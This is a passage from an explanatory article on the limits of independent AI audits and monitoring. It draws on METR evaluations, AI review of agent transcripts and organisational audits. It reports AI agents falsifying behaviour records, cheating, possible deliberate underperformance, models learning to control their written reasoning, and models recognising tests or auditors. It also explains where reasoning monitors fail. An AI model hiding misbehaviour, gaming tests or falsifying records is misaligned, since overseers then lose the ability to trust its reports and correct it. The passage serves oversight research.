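Running more tasks wouldn't show whether the results apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure test results mean much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary more when evaluators test several agents working together than when they test a model alone. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of cooperating agents, so testing one agent at a time might not have predicted it.

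### Audits of models that have been replaced

By the time an audit comes out, the developer may have released another model. If a developer releases a model every two months and an auditor examines the current one once a year, the audit will describe an older model for at least ten months of the year. Illinois' annual audits could have this problem if auditors focused on individual models.

Even frequent reviews can lag behind new models. Anthropic issued a risk report in August 2026, and METR published reviews of two of its sections on 20 October and 5 November. By then, METR had already published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

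Auditors can keep an audit valid for longer by stating in advance which changes it covers. In August 2025 METR examined GPT-5 and concluded that small further improvements to similar models were unlikely to pose certain serious risks. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR could concentrate on whether the new model was a small improvement of that kind, and found no important change in its design, its training incentives or what it could do in the world. This approach saves a lot of work, but the auditor has to learn about every important change, and many small changes can add up to a large one.

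### Watching continuously

Auditors who stay inside the company can see a model while it is still in training and notice when a new one replaces it. They can also examine the company's training and monitoring, which they would need to do to tell whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour. A test before release can't distinguish the two. METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it and so would probably have caught worse. METR said it could become *more* worried if later models seemed much better behaved, since training might have taught them to avoid detection.

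Continuous access takes more staff than occasional reviews, but auditors can save some time by having AI read the records. Suppose a developer has a million transcripts of its agents' work, of which 100 show serious misbehaviour. One person reading 100 a day would need 10,000 days. If an AI reviewer caught 90 of the 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the other transcripts, the person would have about 10,100 to check, which would take 101 days.

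METR used an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. In related research, when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always revealed the clue. Automated review should therefore work best on misbehaviour that is too complicated for a model to plan without written reasoning.

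It will work less well on simpler habits that don't appear in the reasoning, such as treating some users differently. Models can also learn some control over what they write in their reasoning. In an experiment that METR published in April 2026, four models followed instructions about their reasoning 8.8% of the time after a small amount of extra training, up from 2.9%. That rate is still low but could rise. And no reviewer, human or AI, can rely on records that an agent has falsified, as some agents did at OpenAI. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as other critical security systems.

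### Auditing the organisation

Auditors can also concentrate on the company, which usually changes more slowly than its models, so their findings will often still hold after the next model comes out. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR said that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looked much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessing one model at its release. An auditor can find out who can stop a training run, whether staff can overrule a failed safety test, and which internal systems nobody monitors.

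Some of this is easy to test. An auditor could check for the kind of slow response that California alleges at OpenAI by setting off a false alarm on a random night and timing how long staff took to stop the run. The auditor wouldn't need to know anything about the model, and the model couldn't distort the result by recognising the test, although staff could if someone warned them.

A company with excellent procedures can still train a deceptive model, and staff who follow those procedures may not notice. A yearly audit is more useful when it covers the organisation, but this doesn't replace testing the models themselves.

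### What money can and can't fix

Money would pay for more computing power, longer test tasks, unpublished security holes and better protection for confidential files. It would add auditors too, but slowly, because new ones need training and experienced ones mostly have to come from developers, universities or other auditors.

Several other limits need research to overcome, and it isn't clear how long that would take. Nobody yet has a dependable way to build tests that a capable model can't recognise as tests, to find out what a model is concealing when its reasoning doesn't mention it, or to predict from a test how thousands of agents will behave in real use. Funding can speed up this research, but an auditor with ten times METR's budget would still face the same problems today.

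Public inspectors would share most of these limits, including the shortage of experts and tests that can become outdated. But a law could give them as many weeks with a model as they needed, and some governments' security agencies already hold unpublished security holes of the kind EquiStamp would have to buy. Legal powers don't make a test more realistic, though, and a model that responds to an auditor's e-mail address could respond to an official's too.
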